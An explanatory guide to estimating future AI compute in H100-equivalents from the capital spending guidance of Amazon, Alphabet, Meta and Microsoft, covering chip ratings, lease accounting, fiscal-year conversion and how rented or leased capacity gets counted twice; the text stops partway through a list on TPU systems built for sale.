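# Estimating future AI compute from hyperscalers' capital spending guidance

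## What is being converted, and the calculation in outline

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centers, the buildings that house the servers for online services and AI systems. The five that matter most for AI are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. They regularly announce how much they expect to spend on data centers and the equipment inside them. People who forecast AI progress use these figures to estimate how much computing power, or compute, will exist in a year or two. Compute is one of the main inputs to training AI models and running them for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

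### Capital spending and guidance

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on assets that last for years, such as servers, buildings and power equipment. It excludes wages and electricity bills. US public companies report past capex in quarterly and annual filings, and Epoch AI collects the hyperscalers' figures from these filings.

Guidance is a company's public statement of what it expects in a coming period. It is usually a target range for the next quarter or the full year, according to Charles Schwab's *What Is Guidance and How Should Investors React?* With its 2025 results, for example, Meta (2026) forecast capex of $115–135 billion for 2026. By October the range was $135–145 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Both ranges include principal payments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

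Forecasters use guidance because it is public, regular and forward-looking. It also draws on what managers know about their companies' orders and construction, whereas a trend line uses only past spending. The resulting forecasts can differ. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* calculated that the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 if spending kept growing by 70% a year, but the companies' own statements at the time pointed to a slower rise.

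Guidance is a plan, and companies can change it. U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5* lists projections of capital expenditures among "forward-looking statements". A company that attaches meaningful cautions to such a projection has broad protection from private lawsuits if it turns out wrong, and the section creates no duty to update it. Meta moved the bottom of its 2026 range by $20 billion within the year, so the date of a guidance figure matters almost as much as the amount.

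### Accelerators and their rated speed

The part of this spending that produces AI compute goes to accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells the most widely used ones, its GPUs, to many buyers. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centers.

The standard measure of an accelerator's speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication. Chipmakers publish the peak speed a chip would reach if it never had to wait for data. The convenient unit for current chips is the teraFLOP/s, a trillion operations per second.

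A chip has several peak speeds because its speed depends on the number format. A 16-bit format stores each number in 16 binary digits, and an 8-bit format uses 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip processes them faster. As a rough rule, halving the digits doubles the speed. AI developers have learned to work with ever shorter numbers, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes 8-bit and 4-bit formats as the common ones today.

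Sparsity can double the figure again (NVIDIA, 2022). Some neural networks contain zeros in a regular pattern, and a chip with the right circuitry can skip them. A sparse rating is the chip's speed when it skips those zeros, and a dense rating is its speed when it carries out every operation. Dense ratings are the safer basis for a forecast because a network without the pattern gets no speedup.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, shows how far these choices can move a total. NVIDIA lists it at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit and 3,958 in 8-bit, each with an asterisk beside the format's name. The asterisk means "with sparsity", as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page spells out, and the dense values are half as large. Lockwood's technical notes on the chip give all four ratings:

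| Format and rating | One H100, teraFLOP/s | One million H100s, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense | 989 | 0.99 × 10²¹ |
| 16-bit sparse | 1,979 | 1.98 × 10²¹ |
| 8-bit dense | 1,979 | 1.98 × 10²¹ |
| 8-bit sparse | 3,958 | 3.96 × 10²¹ |

Published figures for the same million chips can therefore be either 1 × 10²¹ or 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The figure 1,979 TFLOP/s is especially easy to misread because it is both the sparse 16-bit rating and the dense 8-bit rating.

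Published datasets differ in the numerical precision they use to count compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers large AI computing clusters, uses 16-bit, so a reader has to roughly double its totals before comparing them with an 8-bit count. Its growth rate for the leading clusters, 2.5 times per year, is the same at either precision as long as every chip runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

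The 4-bit format is harder to compare across chips because the H100 does not support it, while Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, does. The think tank IFP judges Blackwell chips substantially more powerful than the H100's generation on 4-bit work. Dividing a new chip's sparse 4-bit rating by the H100's dense 8-bit rating overstates the new chip's relative performance about fourfold, because the 4-bit format and sparsity each double the rating.

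### H100-equivalents

Totals in the region of 10²¹ are hard to picture, and a plain count of chips is misleading because chips differ so much in speed. Many forecasters count in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses this definition:

**H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)**

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's Trainium2 at about two thirds of an H100, so a million of them equal about 0.67 million H100e. Multiplying H100e by the H100's dense 8-bit rating, about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, converts the total back to operations per second. For example, 2.3 million H100e is about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

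Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and the 8-bit format because leading developers now use it for both training and running models. Epoch AI uses a different method to compare chips' value for money, multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format to get bit-operations per second. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800, so the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds give nearly the same result. For most chips, this method and the 8-bit comparison give similar ratios.

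H100e measures a chip's rated speed, which can differ from its useful output because chips vary in memory size, memory speed and software reliability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The gap can be wide for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute. A forecast in H100e may therefore understate the growth in how much work AI systems can do, even if it is right about the hardware.

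### The main formula

With a unit in hand, the conversion from dollars is a chain of multiplications and one division:

**new H100e = capex × share for AI data centers × share of that for IT equipment × share of that for accelerators ÷ chip price per H100e**

The shares narrow the spending in stages. Only part of capex goes to AI data centers; Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses for its retail business. Part of the AI data center money buys IT equipment, meaning servers, accelerators, storage and networking, and the rest pays for land, buildings, cooling and power supply. Accelerators are only one part of the IT equipment. The divisor, the chip price per H100e, is the price the buyer pays for an accelerator alone, divided by its rating in H100e. A chip that cost $30,000 and ran twice as fast as an H100 would have a chip price of $15,000 per H100e.

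Here is the formula with round numbers, all of them invented. A company guides to $100 billion of capex.

- 80% goes to AI data centers, which leaves $80 billion.
- 75% of that goes to IT equipment, which leaves $60 billion.
- 80% of that goes to accelerators, which leaves $48 billion.
- At $15,000 per H100e, $48 billion buys 3.2 million H100e.

Since the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any share changes the answer by the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. Overstating capex and each of the three shares by 10% would make the answer 46% too high.

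A shorter form skips the last two shares:

**new H100e = AI capex ÷ full cost per H100e**

AI capex is the $80 billion from the first step of the example. The full cost per H100e is all the capital spending needed to put one H100-equivalent into service. Besides the accelerator it covers the rest of the server, networking and the building, along with items that are easy to forget, such as the electrical substations, outside cabling and land that Epoch AI includes in its model of a large AI data center. If the full cost is $25,000, the company gets $80 billion ÷ $25,000 = 3.2 million H100e, the same as before. The agreement is no accident, because the two prices are linked:

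**full cost per H100e = chip price per H100e ÷ (IT equipment share × accelerator share)**

In the example, that is $15,000 ÷ (0.75 × 0.80) = $25,000. The short form suits a forecaster who has a good estimate of what whole data centers cost. The long form needs more inputs but shows each assumption, so a reader who doubts one can change it.

The chip price of $15,000 applies only to the $48 billion accelerator budget, and the full cost of $25,000 only to the whole $80 billion. Dividing the $80 billion by the chip price gives 5.3 million H100e, two thirds too many, because it counts money for buildings and cables as money for chips. Dividing the $48 billion by the full cost gives 1.9 million, 40% too few, because it deducts the cost of the building twice. The two prices are easy to confuse because both are in dollars per H100e and the same publisher may issue both kinds of estimate. The chip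 costs in Epoch AI's sales database leave out servers, clusters and facilities, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a cost for the whole site, about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is IT hardware.

### Additions in a year and the stock in service

The formula gives the compute that one year's spending buys. That is an addition, and it is a different quantity from the stock, which is all the compute in service on a given date:

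**stock at end of year = stock at start of year + additions − retirements**

Suppose the invented company starts the year with 2 million H100e, retires nothing and brings all its new chips into service by December. It ends the year with 5.2 million, 2.6 times what it had. If its capex and all the other inputs stay the same the next year, it adds another 3.2 million. Its annual additions have not grown, but its stock rises by 62% to 8.4 million. "Compute growth" can mean growth in either additions or stock, and forecasts that seem contradictory sometimes differ only in which one they use.

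The stock of AI compute and the amount installed each year have so far grown at similar rates, because spending has risen so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, while the amount installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e, which implies that roughly 10 million of them were added in 2025. Epoch AI does not subtract retirements because old chips make up too little of the total to matter much. By late 2026, Epoch AI found, quarterly additions had been growing about 2.5 times per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If spending levels off, additions will stop growing long before the stock does, and retirements will begin to affect the total significantly.

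The main alternative to this method starts with the chip sellers. You and colleagues estimate AMD's and Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and divide it by average selling prices. This gives the number of chips shipped to all buyers without any assumption about buildings or IT shares. But sales figures stop at the latest reported quarter, so a forecast needs another basis for projecting beyond it, such as the limits on chip production that Dean (2025) used instead of capex in *Compute Forecast*.

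## Put the companies' guidance on a common basis

Capex is the first number in the formula, and it comes from the companies themselves. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four companies' October guidance to get $720–740 billion for 2026, but that sum mixes several definitions of capex. The differences change the 2026 total by only a few percent, but in July one company moved its forecast by $15 billion just by changing its definition.

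### The latest guidance

All four forecasts cover calendar 2026.

| Company | Guidance, $ billion | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 220 | October 29, 2026 | Cash spending on property and equipment |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | October 28, 2026 | Cash purchases of property and equipment |
| Meta | 135–145 | October 2026 | Purchases, plus principal payments on finance leases |
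| Microsoft | about 170 | October 28, 2026 | Purchases, plus the full value of new finance leases |
| Total | 720–740 | | Mixed |

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated the $220 billion figure on the company's third-quarter call. That figure covers robots, semiconductors and satellites as well as data centers, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍), a Chinese-language account of the call, specifies that the forecast is for cash capex. Alphabet left its guidance range unchanged in October, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

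The total in the worked example covers only Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. It leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which are also large spenders, so a total for the whole industry would be higher. Oracle's fiscal year runs from June to May, so its annual guidance never matches a calendar year. In December 2025 it expected to spend about $50 billion in the year to May 2026. CoreWeave rents much of its capacity to companies such as Microsoft, so adding its capex to theirs can count the same chips twice (see the next section). SpaceX's capex covers rockets and satellites as well as data centers for its AI division.

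### From fiscal years to calendar years

Microsoft's fiscal year starts on July 1, so its release for the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, *FY27 Q1*, is labeled fiscal 2027. But Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, gave the $170 billion figure for calendar 2026, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

Microsoft's quarterly figures line up with calendar quarters. The company reported the first calendar quarter on its April call (Microsoft, 2026) and the second on its July call (Microsoft, 2026). AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* summarizes the October call, which covered the third quarter and included a forecast for the fourth.

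| Quarter of 2026 | Microsoft's label | Capex, $ billion | New finance leases | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | FY26 Q3 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 30.9 |
| April–June | FY26 Q4 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 35.8 |
| July–September | FY27 Q1 | 45.2 | 7.4 | 39.4 |
| October–December | FY27 Q2 | over 50 (forecast) | | |

To convert fiscal years to a calendar year, a forecaster adds the second half of one fiscal year to the first half of the next:

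- Second half of fiscal 2026: 31.9 + 41.0 = $72.9 billion.
- First half of fiscal 2027: 45.2 + 51.9 = $97.1 billion, where 51.9 is the amount that brings the year to 170.
- Calendar 2026: 72.9 + 97.1 = $170 billion.

The $51.9 billion fits the forecast of "over 50" for the last quarter. Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in January to June 2027. If the $170 billion were for fiscal 2027, only $73 billion would be left for those months, 25% less than in the previous six.

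Oracle's quarters end in August, November, February and May, so no set of four matches a calendar year exactly. The closest set for 2026 is the last two quarters of fiscal 2026 and the first two of fiscal 2027, which run from December 2025 to November 2026. Adding quarters is better than taking five twelfths of one fiscal year and seven twelfths of the next, because spending has been rising quickly within each year.

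### Cash, finance leases and operating leases

A company can buy a data center or lease one. The lease can be a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, or an operating lease, which resembles ordinary rent. None of the four companies counts operating leases as capex, but they differ in how they treat finance leases.

Suppose a company leases a building for ten years from the start of 2026, under a finance lease worth $10 billion before interest. Microsoft's method adds the whole $10 billion to capex in the quarter when the lease begins. Meta's method adds the repayments, about $1 billion a year. Amazon and Alphabet use cash measures, which add nothing in any year.

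Microsoft publishes enough detail to compare its capex with its cash payments. From January to September 2026, its capex was $118.1 billion, including $17.7 billion of new finance leases, and it paid $106.1 billion in cash for property and equipment. Without the leases, capex was $100.4 billion, which is $5.7 billion less than the cash paid. These figures differ because Microsoft records equipment when it arrives and may pay for it in a different quarter. Cash payments were 90% of total capex, including leases. At the same ratio, guidance of $170 billion corresponds to about $153 billion in cash.

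For Amazon the adjustment is smaller and goes the other way. 鲍 gives its cash capex for July to September as $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald, who includes finance leases, gives $78.7 billion, which is 3.7% higher. Leases may not explain the whole difference, because Amazon's cash flow figures also subtract sale proceeds and incentives (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026). Applied to the full year, 3.7% would add about $8 billion to the $220 billion.

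A company can also change which leases count as finance leases by revising how long it expects its buildings to last. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the estimated useful life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 to 25 years. US accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, and many companies draw the line at 75%. A 12-year lease covers 80% of a 15-year life but only 48% of a 25-year life, so under the longer estimate it counts as an operating lease and is left out of capex.

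The change in definition lowered Microsoft's forecast for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion. Hood said that expectations were otherwise unchanged. A forecaster who read the change as a spending cut would have reduced the expected number of chips by 8%, even though Microsoft's finance leases in that period were mainly for large data center sites. The October figure of $170 billion would be about $185 billion under the old definition.

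### Epoch AI's consistent series

Epoch AI avoided these differences by calculating capex from regulatory filings instead of using the figures companies give on their calls. US companies label the numbers in these filings with standard machine-readable tags, so software can find the same item in every company's accounts. Epoch AI used the tags to extract cash spending on property and equipment and the value of new finance leases, then added the two. In the example above, its method would count the full $10 billion in the first year, whichever company signed the lease.

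The series totals nearly $500 billion in 2025 for the five hyperscalers, including Oracle. It has grown by about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fast enough to quadruple in less than three years.

The method works only for past spending, because guidance has no tags and companies rarely forecast cash and leases separately. Changes in lease accounting also affect it. Microsoft's longer building lives will reduce its new finance leases from July 2026, so the series will then grow more slowly than the building work.

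Epoch AI's definition is still the best target for adjusting guidance, because it treats every company alike and counts a leased asset when it becomes available. By that definition, Microsoft spent $123.8 billion from January to September, with $106.1 billion in cash and $17.7 billion in leases. This is 5% more than Microsoft's own capex figure, and the difference comes from the time between delivery and payment. The worked example leaves out this difference because chips count toward compute from when they arrive, regardless of when the buyer pays.

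The series' growth trend also came closer to the companies' October guidance for 2026 than their first guidance did. Continued growth of 70% implied $770 billion of spending by the five companies in 2026. At the start of the year, the four companies other than Oracle together guided to about $645 billion, so Oracle would have had to spend $125 billion to keep the group on trend. By October, the four were guiding to about $730 billion, and Oracle needed to spend only $40 billion.

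### Ranges and point estimates

Alphabet and Meta give ranges, while Amazon and Microsoft give single figures qualified by "approximately" or "about". The simplest approach is to use the midpoint of each range, $200 billion for Alphabet and $140 billion for Meta, and the single figures as given. The total is 220 + 200 + 140 + 170 = $730 billion.

The width of the $720–740 billion range is a poor measure of uncertainty because it comes entirely from Alphabet's and Meta's guidance and assumes no error for the other two companies, which account for more than half the total. Microsoft's guidance for single quarters, "over $50 billion", is harder to convert because it gives a minimum but no maximum. Forecasters can reasonably use the minimum as the estimate if they remember that the company meant a little more.

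### How the 2026 guidance moved

| Company | Start of year, $ billion | July | October | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | +10% |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | +11% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | +12% |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | +21% |
| Sum of midpoints | 645 | 732.5 | 730 | +13% |

The three companies that gave their own figures at the start of the year all raised them by 10–12%. Microsoft's 21% increase is less reliable because its starting point is an outsider's estimate.

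Fitzgerald's tally also omits April, when Microsoft's forecast peaked at about $190 billion. About $25 billion of that was for higher component prices, so part of the year's increase in guidance adds no compute. In the formula, that $25 billion should appear as a higher chip price.

The forecast dropped by $20 billion from April to October, $15 billion because of the change in building lives and $5 billion because of late deliveries. Microsoft had expected to spend more than $50 billion from July to September but spent $45.2 billion. Hood attributed part of the shortfall to delays in capacity from the outside companies that supply Microsoft with data center space and computing equipment.

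For example, IREN, a neocloud, delayed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or possibly the end of February. It said that a customer had revised its design and that supplier schedules had also contributed. IREN did not name the customer, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Microsoft had asked for a networking upgrade to IREN capacity.

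A short delay can move billions of dollars from one calendar year to the next, because Microsoft records a finance lease at full value when it begins. A lease that starts in January instead of December counts entirely toward the later year. Microsoft expects the late capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, according to AlphaSense, so the $5 billion is better treated as postponed than as canceled.

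### Guidance against outcome

Guidance given at the start of a year has recently been too low. The table compares the first dollar figure each company gave during the year with what it spent that year. Amazon's first figure for 2025 annualizes its latest quarterly spending of $26.3 billion, which the company called representative of the year ahead in February 2025.

| Company and year | First guidance, $ billion | Spent, $ billion | Difference from midpoint |
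|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 30–37 | 39.2 | +17% |
| Meta, 2025 | 60–65 | 72.2 | +16% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about 75 | about 90 | +20% |
| Amazon, 2025 | about 105 | 128 | +22% |

At the start of 2024 Amazon and Alphabet said only that spending would rise. Microsoft mostly guided one quarter at a time in those years, and its record is more mixed:

- For July–September 2025 it forecast $30 billion and spent $34.9 billion, 16% more, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported.
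- For April–June 2026 it forecast over $40 billion and spent $41 billion.
- For July–September 2026 it forecast over $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion, at least 10% less.

The four annual comparisons average 19%, so a forecaster working from first guidance could multiply it by about 1.2, with 1.1 to 1.25 as a plausible range. Increasing the $645 billion from the start of 2026 by 19% gives about $770 billion, 5% above the October guidance. The evidence for this correction is thin. All four cases come from two years of a boom in which demand for AI kept exceeding the companies' plans, so they amount to little more than one observation. In a downturn, the companies would probably spend less than their first guidance, and the correction would need to be downward.

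By late October the correction no longer applies, because companies have already reported three quarters of the year and only the last is uncertain. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending from January to September at just over $515 billion. Subtracting the other three companies' spending leaves about $179 billion for Amazon.

| Company | January–September, $ billion | July–September | Left for October–December | Change from July–September |
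|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 179 | 78.7 | about 41 | −48% |
| Alphabet | 132.0 | 51.4 | 63–73 | +23% to +42% |
| Meta | 85.8 | 34.9 | 49–59 | +41% to +70% |
| Microsoft | 118.1 | 45.2 | about 52 | +15% |
| Total | about 515 | 210 | 205–225 | −2% to +7% |

The total looks easy to reach, since the four companies need to spend only about as much as they did in the previous quarter. The individual forecasts look less secure. Meta has to raise its quarterly spending by at least 41% to reach the bottom of its range, after a rise of 12% in the quarter before. Amazon's spending would have to fall by almost half to match its guidance. This overstates the fall by a few billion dollars, because Amazon's guidance is for cash and Fitzgerald's figures include finance leases. If Amazon spent as much in the last quarter as it did from July to September, it would end the year near $258 billion.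 Errors at Amazon and Meta may well offset each other, so the total deserves more trust than any one company's figure.

The four companies' combined spending rose by 22% between the second quarter and the third. If it rises by 22% again in the fourth, the year's total will be about $770 billion. If it instead falls back to the second quarter's level, about $172 billion, the total will be just under $690 billion. Microsoft's quarterly misses suggest a slightly narrower range, since an error of 10–16% on the roughly $215 billion still to be spent would move the annual total by $22–34 billion.

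### The 2026 total for the worked example

| Step | Effect, $ billion | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Add the midpoints and single figures | | 730 |
| Convert to calendar 2026 | 0 | 730 |
| Add Amazon's new finance leases | 0 to +8 | 730–738 |
| Correct for past errors in guidance | 0 | 730–738 |
| Round to the nearest 10, using the middle of the range | | 730 |

The worked example uses **$730 billion, with a range of $690–770 billion**, for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in calendar 2026. By Epoch AI's definition, the central figure is probably a little low, because Alphabet's guidance excludes new finance leases and Meta's counts finance leases only as they are repaid. The total also excludes the $15 billion of leases that Microsoft reclassified in July, because it uses Microsoft's new useful lives for buildings.

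## Add rented capacity without counting it twice

Capex shows roughly what a company buys. But companies also rent chips from one another, lease buildings and sell chips to customers, so a company's capex can differ widely from the compute it uses. The right treatment depends on which of three quantities the forecaster wants:

- **Compute owned** is the chips that belong to a company, whoever runs work on them.
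- **Compute used** is the chips on which a company can run its own work, whoever owns them.
- **The world total** is all chips, with each one counted once.

The first two are linked:

**compute used = compute owned − compute rented out + compute rented in**

SpaceX is a clear example because it both rents out chips and develops AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts SpaceX's fleet at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Anthropic, which develops Claude, rents about 280,000 of them at one site, which left about 1.1 million for SpaceX's own AI lab. Google was due to start renting another 280,000 or so in October. Without new chips, that would have left the lab with about 840,000, or fewer, because Anthropic also rents part of a second site.

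Epoch AI has estimated the compute that the largest AI labs use, and the gap from ownership is large in both directions. These are its central estimates for the end of 2025:

| Parent company and lab | Owned by the company, million H100e | Used by the lab, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | 4.98 | 1.58 |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 |
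| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 |

Some of the chips in the gap at Alphabet and Meta are not yet installed. Most of the others run advertising and other products or, at Alphabet, serve cloud customers. OpenAI's own capex is a poor guide to what it can train, and assigning all of Alphabet's chips to DeepMind would overstate DeepMind's compute about threefold.

### Chips rented from a neocloud

A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and its biggest customer accounted for 72% of its revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks this customer is almost certainly Microsoft. It estimates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. If revenue is proportional to compute, Microsoft was using about 350,000 of them in early 2026. CoreWeave paid for those chips out of its own capex.

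Microsoft's capex includes a contract for rented capacity only if the contract counts as a finance lease. Late deliveries lowered Microsoft's guidance in October, which suggests that at least some of its rented capacity is under finance leases.

To convert rent into compute, divide it by the hourly price:

**rented H100e = annual rent ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)**

Meta has signed cloud contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, another neocloud. Epoch AI estimates that the reported deals will cost $7–8 billion a year once fully running, and that Meta paid about $1.34 per H100e-hour in 2025. At that price, $7.5 billion a year rents about 640,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Meta owned at the end of 2025. A forecast of Meta's usable compute based on capex alone would leave out most or all of this rented capacity.

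The answer depends heavily on the price. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour if they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes. At that price, Meta's $7.5 billion would rent only 190,000 H100e. Alphabet's managers described outside capacity such as SpaceX's as an expensive short-term measure, according to a summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Long contracts are usually cheaper, so a forecaster should match the price to the contract's length and date.

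Short-term leases can also be large. Alphabet (2026) disclosed in its second-quarter filing that in June it signed a short-term lease starting in the third quarter, with a commitment of about $5.8 billion. The filing does not name the landlord. Rent on a short-term lease is normally an operating cost, so the lease would add to the compute Alphabet uses without adding to its capex.

### How the same chips get counted twice

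Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on an AI data center. At the first section's hypothetical full cost of $25,000 per H100e, that buys 400,000 H100e. A tenant then leases all of them for five years and announces a $20 billion commitment.

A forecaster who adds the two announcements gets $30 billion, and dividing by $25,000 gives 1.2 million H100e. The true number is 400,000.

| | Cloud company, H100e | Tenant, H100e | Total, H100e |
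|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Compute used | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Both announcements converted | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 |

The sum counts the leased chips twice, because the cloud company's capex already includes them. It also counts the full $20 billion commitment, part of which pays for electricity, staff, interest and the landlord's profit. Correcting only the second error would cut the commitment to the $10 billion that the data center cost. The total would then be 800,000, still twice the true number.

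The same problem arises when a forecaster adds Microsoft's capex to that of CoreWeave, which guided to $30–35 billion for 2026. Microsoft's capex from January to September included $17.7 billion of new finance leases, so the overlap in those months cannot exceed that amount. It is probably much smaller, because the leases were mainly for large data center sites and CoreWeave is only one possible landlord.

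### Leased buildings with the tenant's own servers

Oracle leases its data centers but buys the equipment inside them. It told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to "revenue-generating equipment", while leases cover land, buildings and power. Oracle starts paying for these leases only when the landlord delivers a finished data center.

A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore buys more chips than a dollar spent by a company that builds its own sites. We can estimate how many more using the invented inputs from the first section, where 75% of AI data center spending went to IT equipment, 80% of that went to accelerators, and accelerators cost $15,000 per H100e.

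- A company that builds its own sites spends $10 billion. Of this, $7.5 billion goes to IT equipment and $6 billion to accelerators, which buys 400,000 H100e.
- A company that leases its sites also spends $10 billion, all of it on IT equipment. Accelerators take $8 billion, which buys about 533,000 H100e, a third more.

Epoch AI made a correction of this kind when it estimated who bought Nvidia's chips in 2025. Oracle's capex was about half of Meta's, which implied a 6% share of Nvidia's AI chip sales. Epoch AI raised the share to 7–8%, largely because Oracle spends little of its capex on buildings.

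By contrast, the landlord's spending should not be converted into chips when the tenant buys the hardware. At Stargate Abilene, a large data center campus in Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing hardware, Crusoe and Blue Owl own the site, and OpenAI uses the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, which count as owned by Oracle and used by OpenAI. Crusoe and Blue Owl have spent heavily on the project without buying any of those chips, so dividing their capex by a full cost per H100e would add chips that do not exist to the estimate.

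A world total that uses the full cost should include the landlord's spending. In the example, the building for the second company's servers would cost $3.3 billion. Adding this to the $10 billion and dividing by the full cost of $25,000 per H100e gives 533,000 H100e, the same as before. A forecaster can either convert the tenant's equipment spending alone or convert both companies' spending together at the full cost.

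### Joint ventures

Meta owns 20% of joint-venture data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and has committed to pay 20% of their expected $41 billion cost, according to Fitzgerald. Meta's share is $8.2 billion, and the other investors supply the remaining $32.8 billion. Meta will lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029.

Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's 20% would appear in its capex or on its balance sheet as an investment. This matters little for 2026, because even the whole $8.2 billion is only about 6% of Meta's guidance for the year. The other investors' $32.8 billion matters more in later years, because it pays for capacity that Meta will use but never appears in Meta's capex as construction spending. Once the leases begin, Meta's capex can include at most the principal payments.

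If the ventures provide only the facilities and Meta buys the servers, the chips will appear in full in Meta's capex, and Meta's position at those two sites will resemble Oracle's. Estimating chips from the ventures' $41 billion as well would then count them twice.

Some ventures own the chips too. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of SpaceX's AI data centers, but Epoch AI assigns the whole site to SpaceX's AI business for simplicity. Splitting the chips by ownership stake would be equally valid. A total counts chips twice only if it assigns all of them to the operator and also assigns the other investors their shares.

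### Purchase commitments and leases not yet begun

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later. Alphabet's finance chief said on the October call that the company had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The total of $1.08 trillion is more than five times Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026.

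Most of this money will not buy compute soon. The commitments stood at $811 billion at the end of June, of which $200.7 billion was due within a year, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Some of the money will never buy compute, because the commitments cover electricity, inventory and licenses for content such as video as well as chips and data centers. Dividing the full $924 billion by the invented price of $25,000 per H100e would give 37 million H100e, well above the world's total at the end of 2025.

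The commitments are a separate figure from Alphabet's capex budget, as the Chinese report says, but the two overlap over time. When Alphabet takes delivery of chips for its own data centers, the payments become capex in that year. A forecaster who adds the commitments to guidance for the same years counts those chips twice.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $130.5 billion in data center and energy leases that had not started by the end of September. Leases not yet started totaled $85.2 billion in June, when Alphabet expected them to start between 2026 and 2031 and run for one to 26 years. These leases provide no capacity until they start, and many will provide buildings without chips.

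Rijo reports that Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. A backstop is a promise to pay if the tenant does not. If the tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the site. Until then, these promises add nothing to the compute Alphabet owns or uses.

Commitments are more useful as evidence about later years. Alphabet's commitments rose by $113 billion in the third quarter, even as the company kept spending. That supports its statement that capex will increase significantly in 2027, but it doesn't show how much of the increase will go to chips.

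### TPU systems built for sale

Alphabet also pays for chips that are never counted in its capex. It used to keep all its TPUs and rent them out through Google Cloud, but it now sells complete TPU systems to some customers. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in October that the systems were going into customers' own data centers and to other providers, including Oracle and Crux AI (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, has a $16.8 billion contract with Google.

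The cost of these systems passes through Alphabet's accounts in three steps:

1. Alphabet pays manufacturers for the hardware and records it as inventory, meaning goods for sale.
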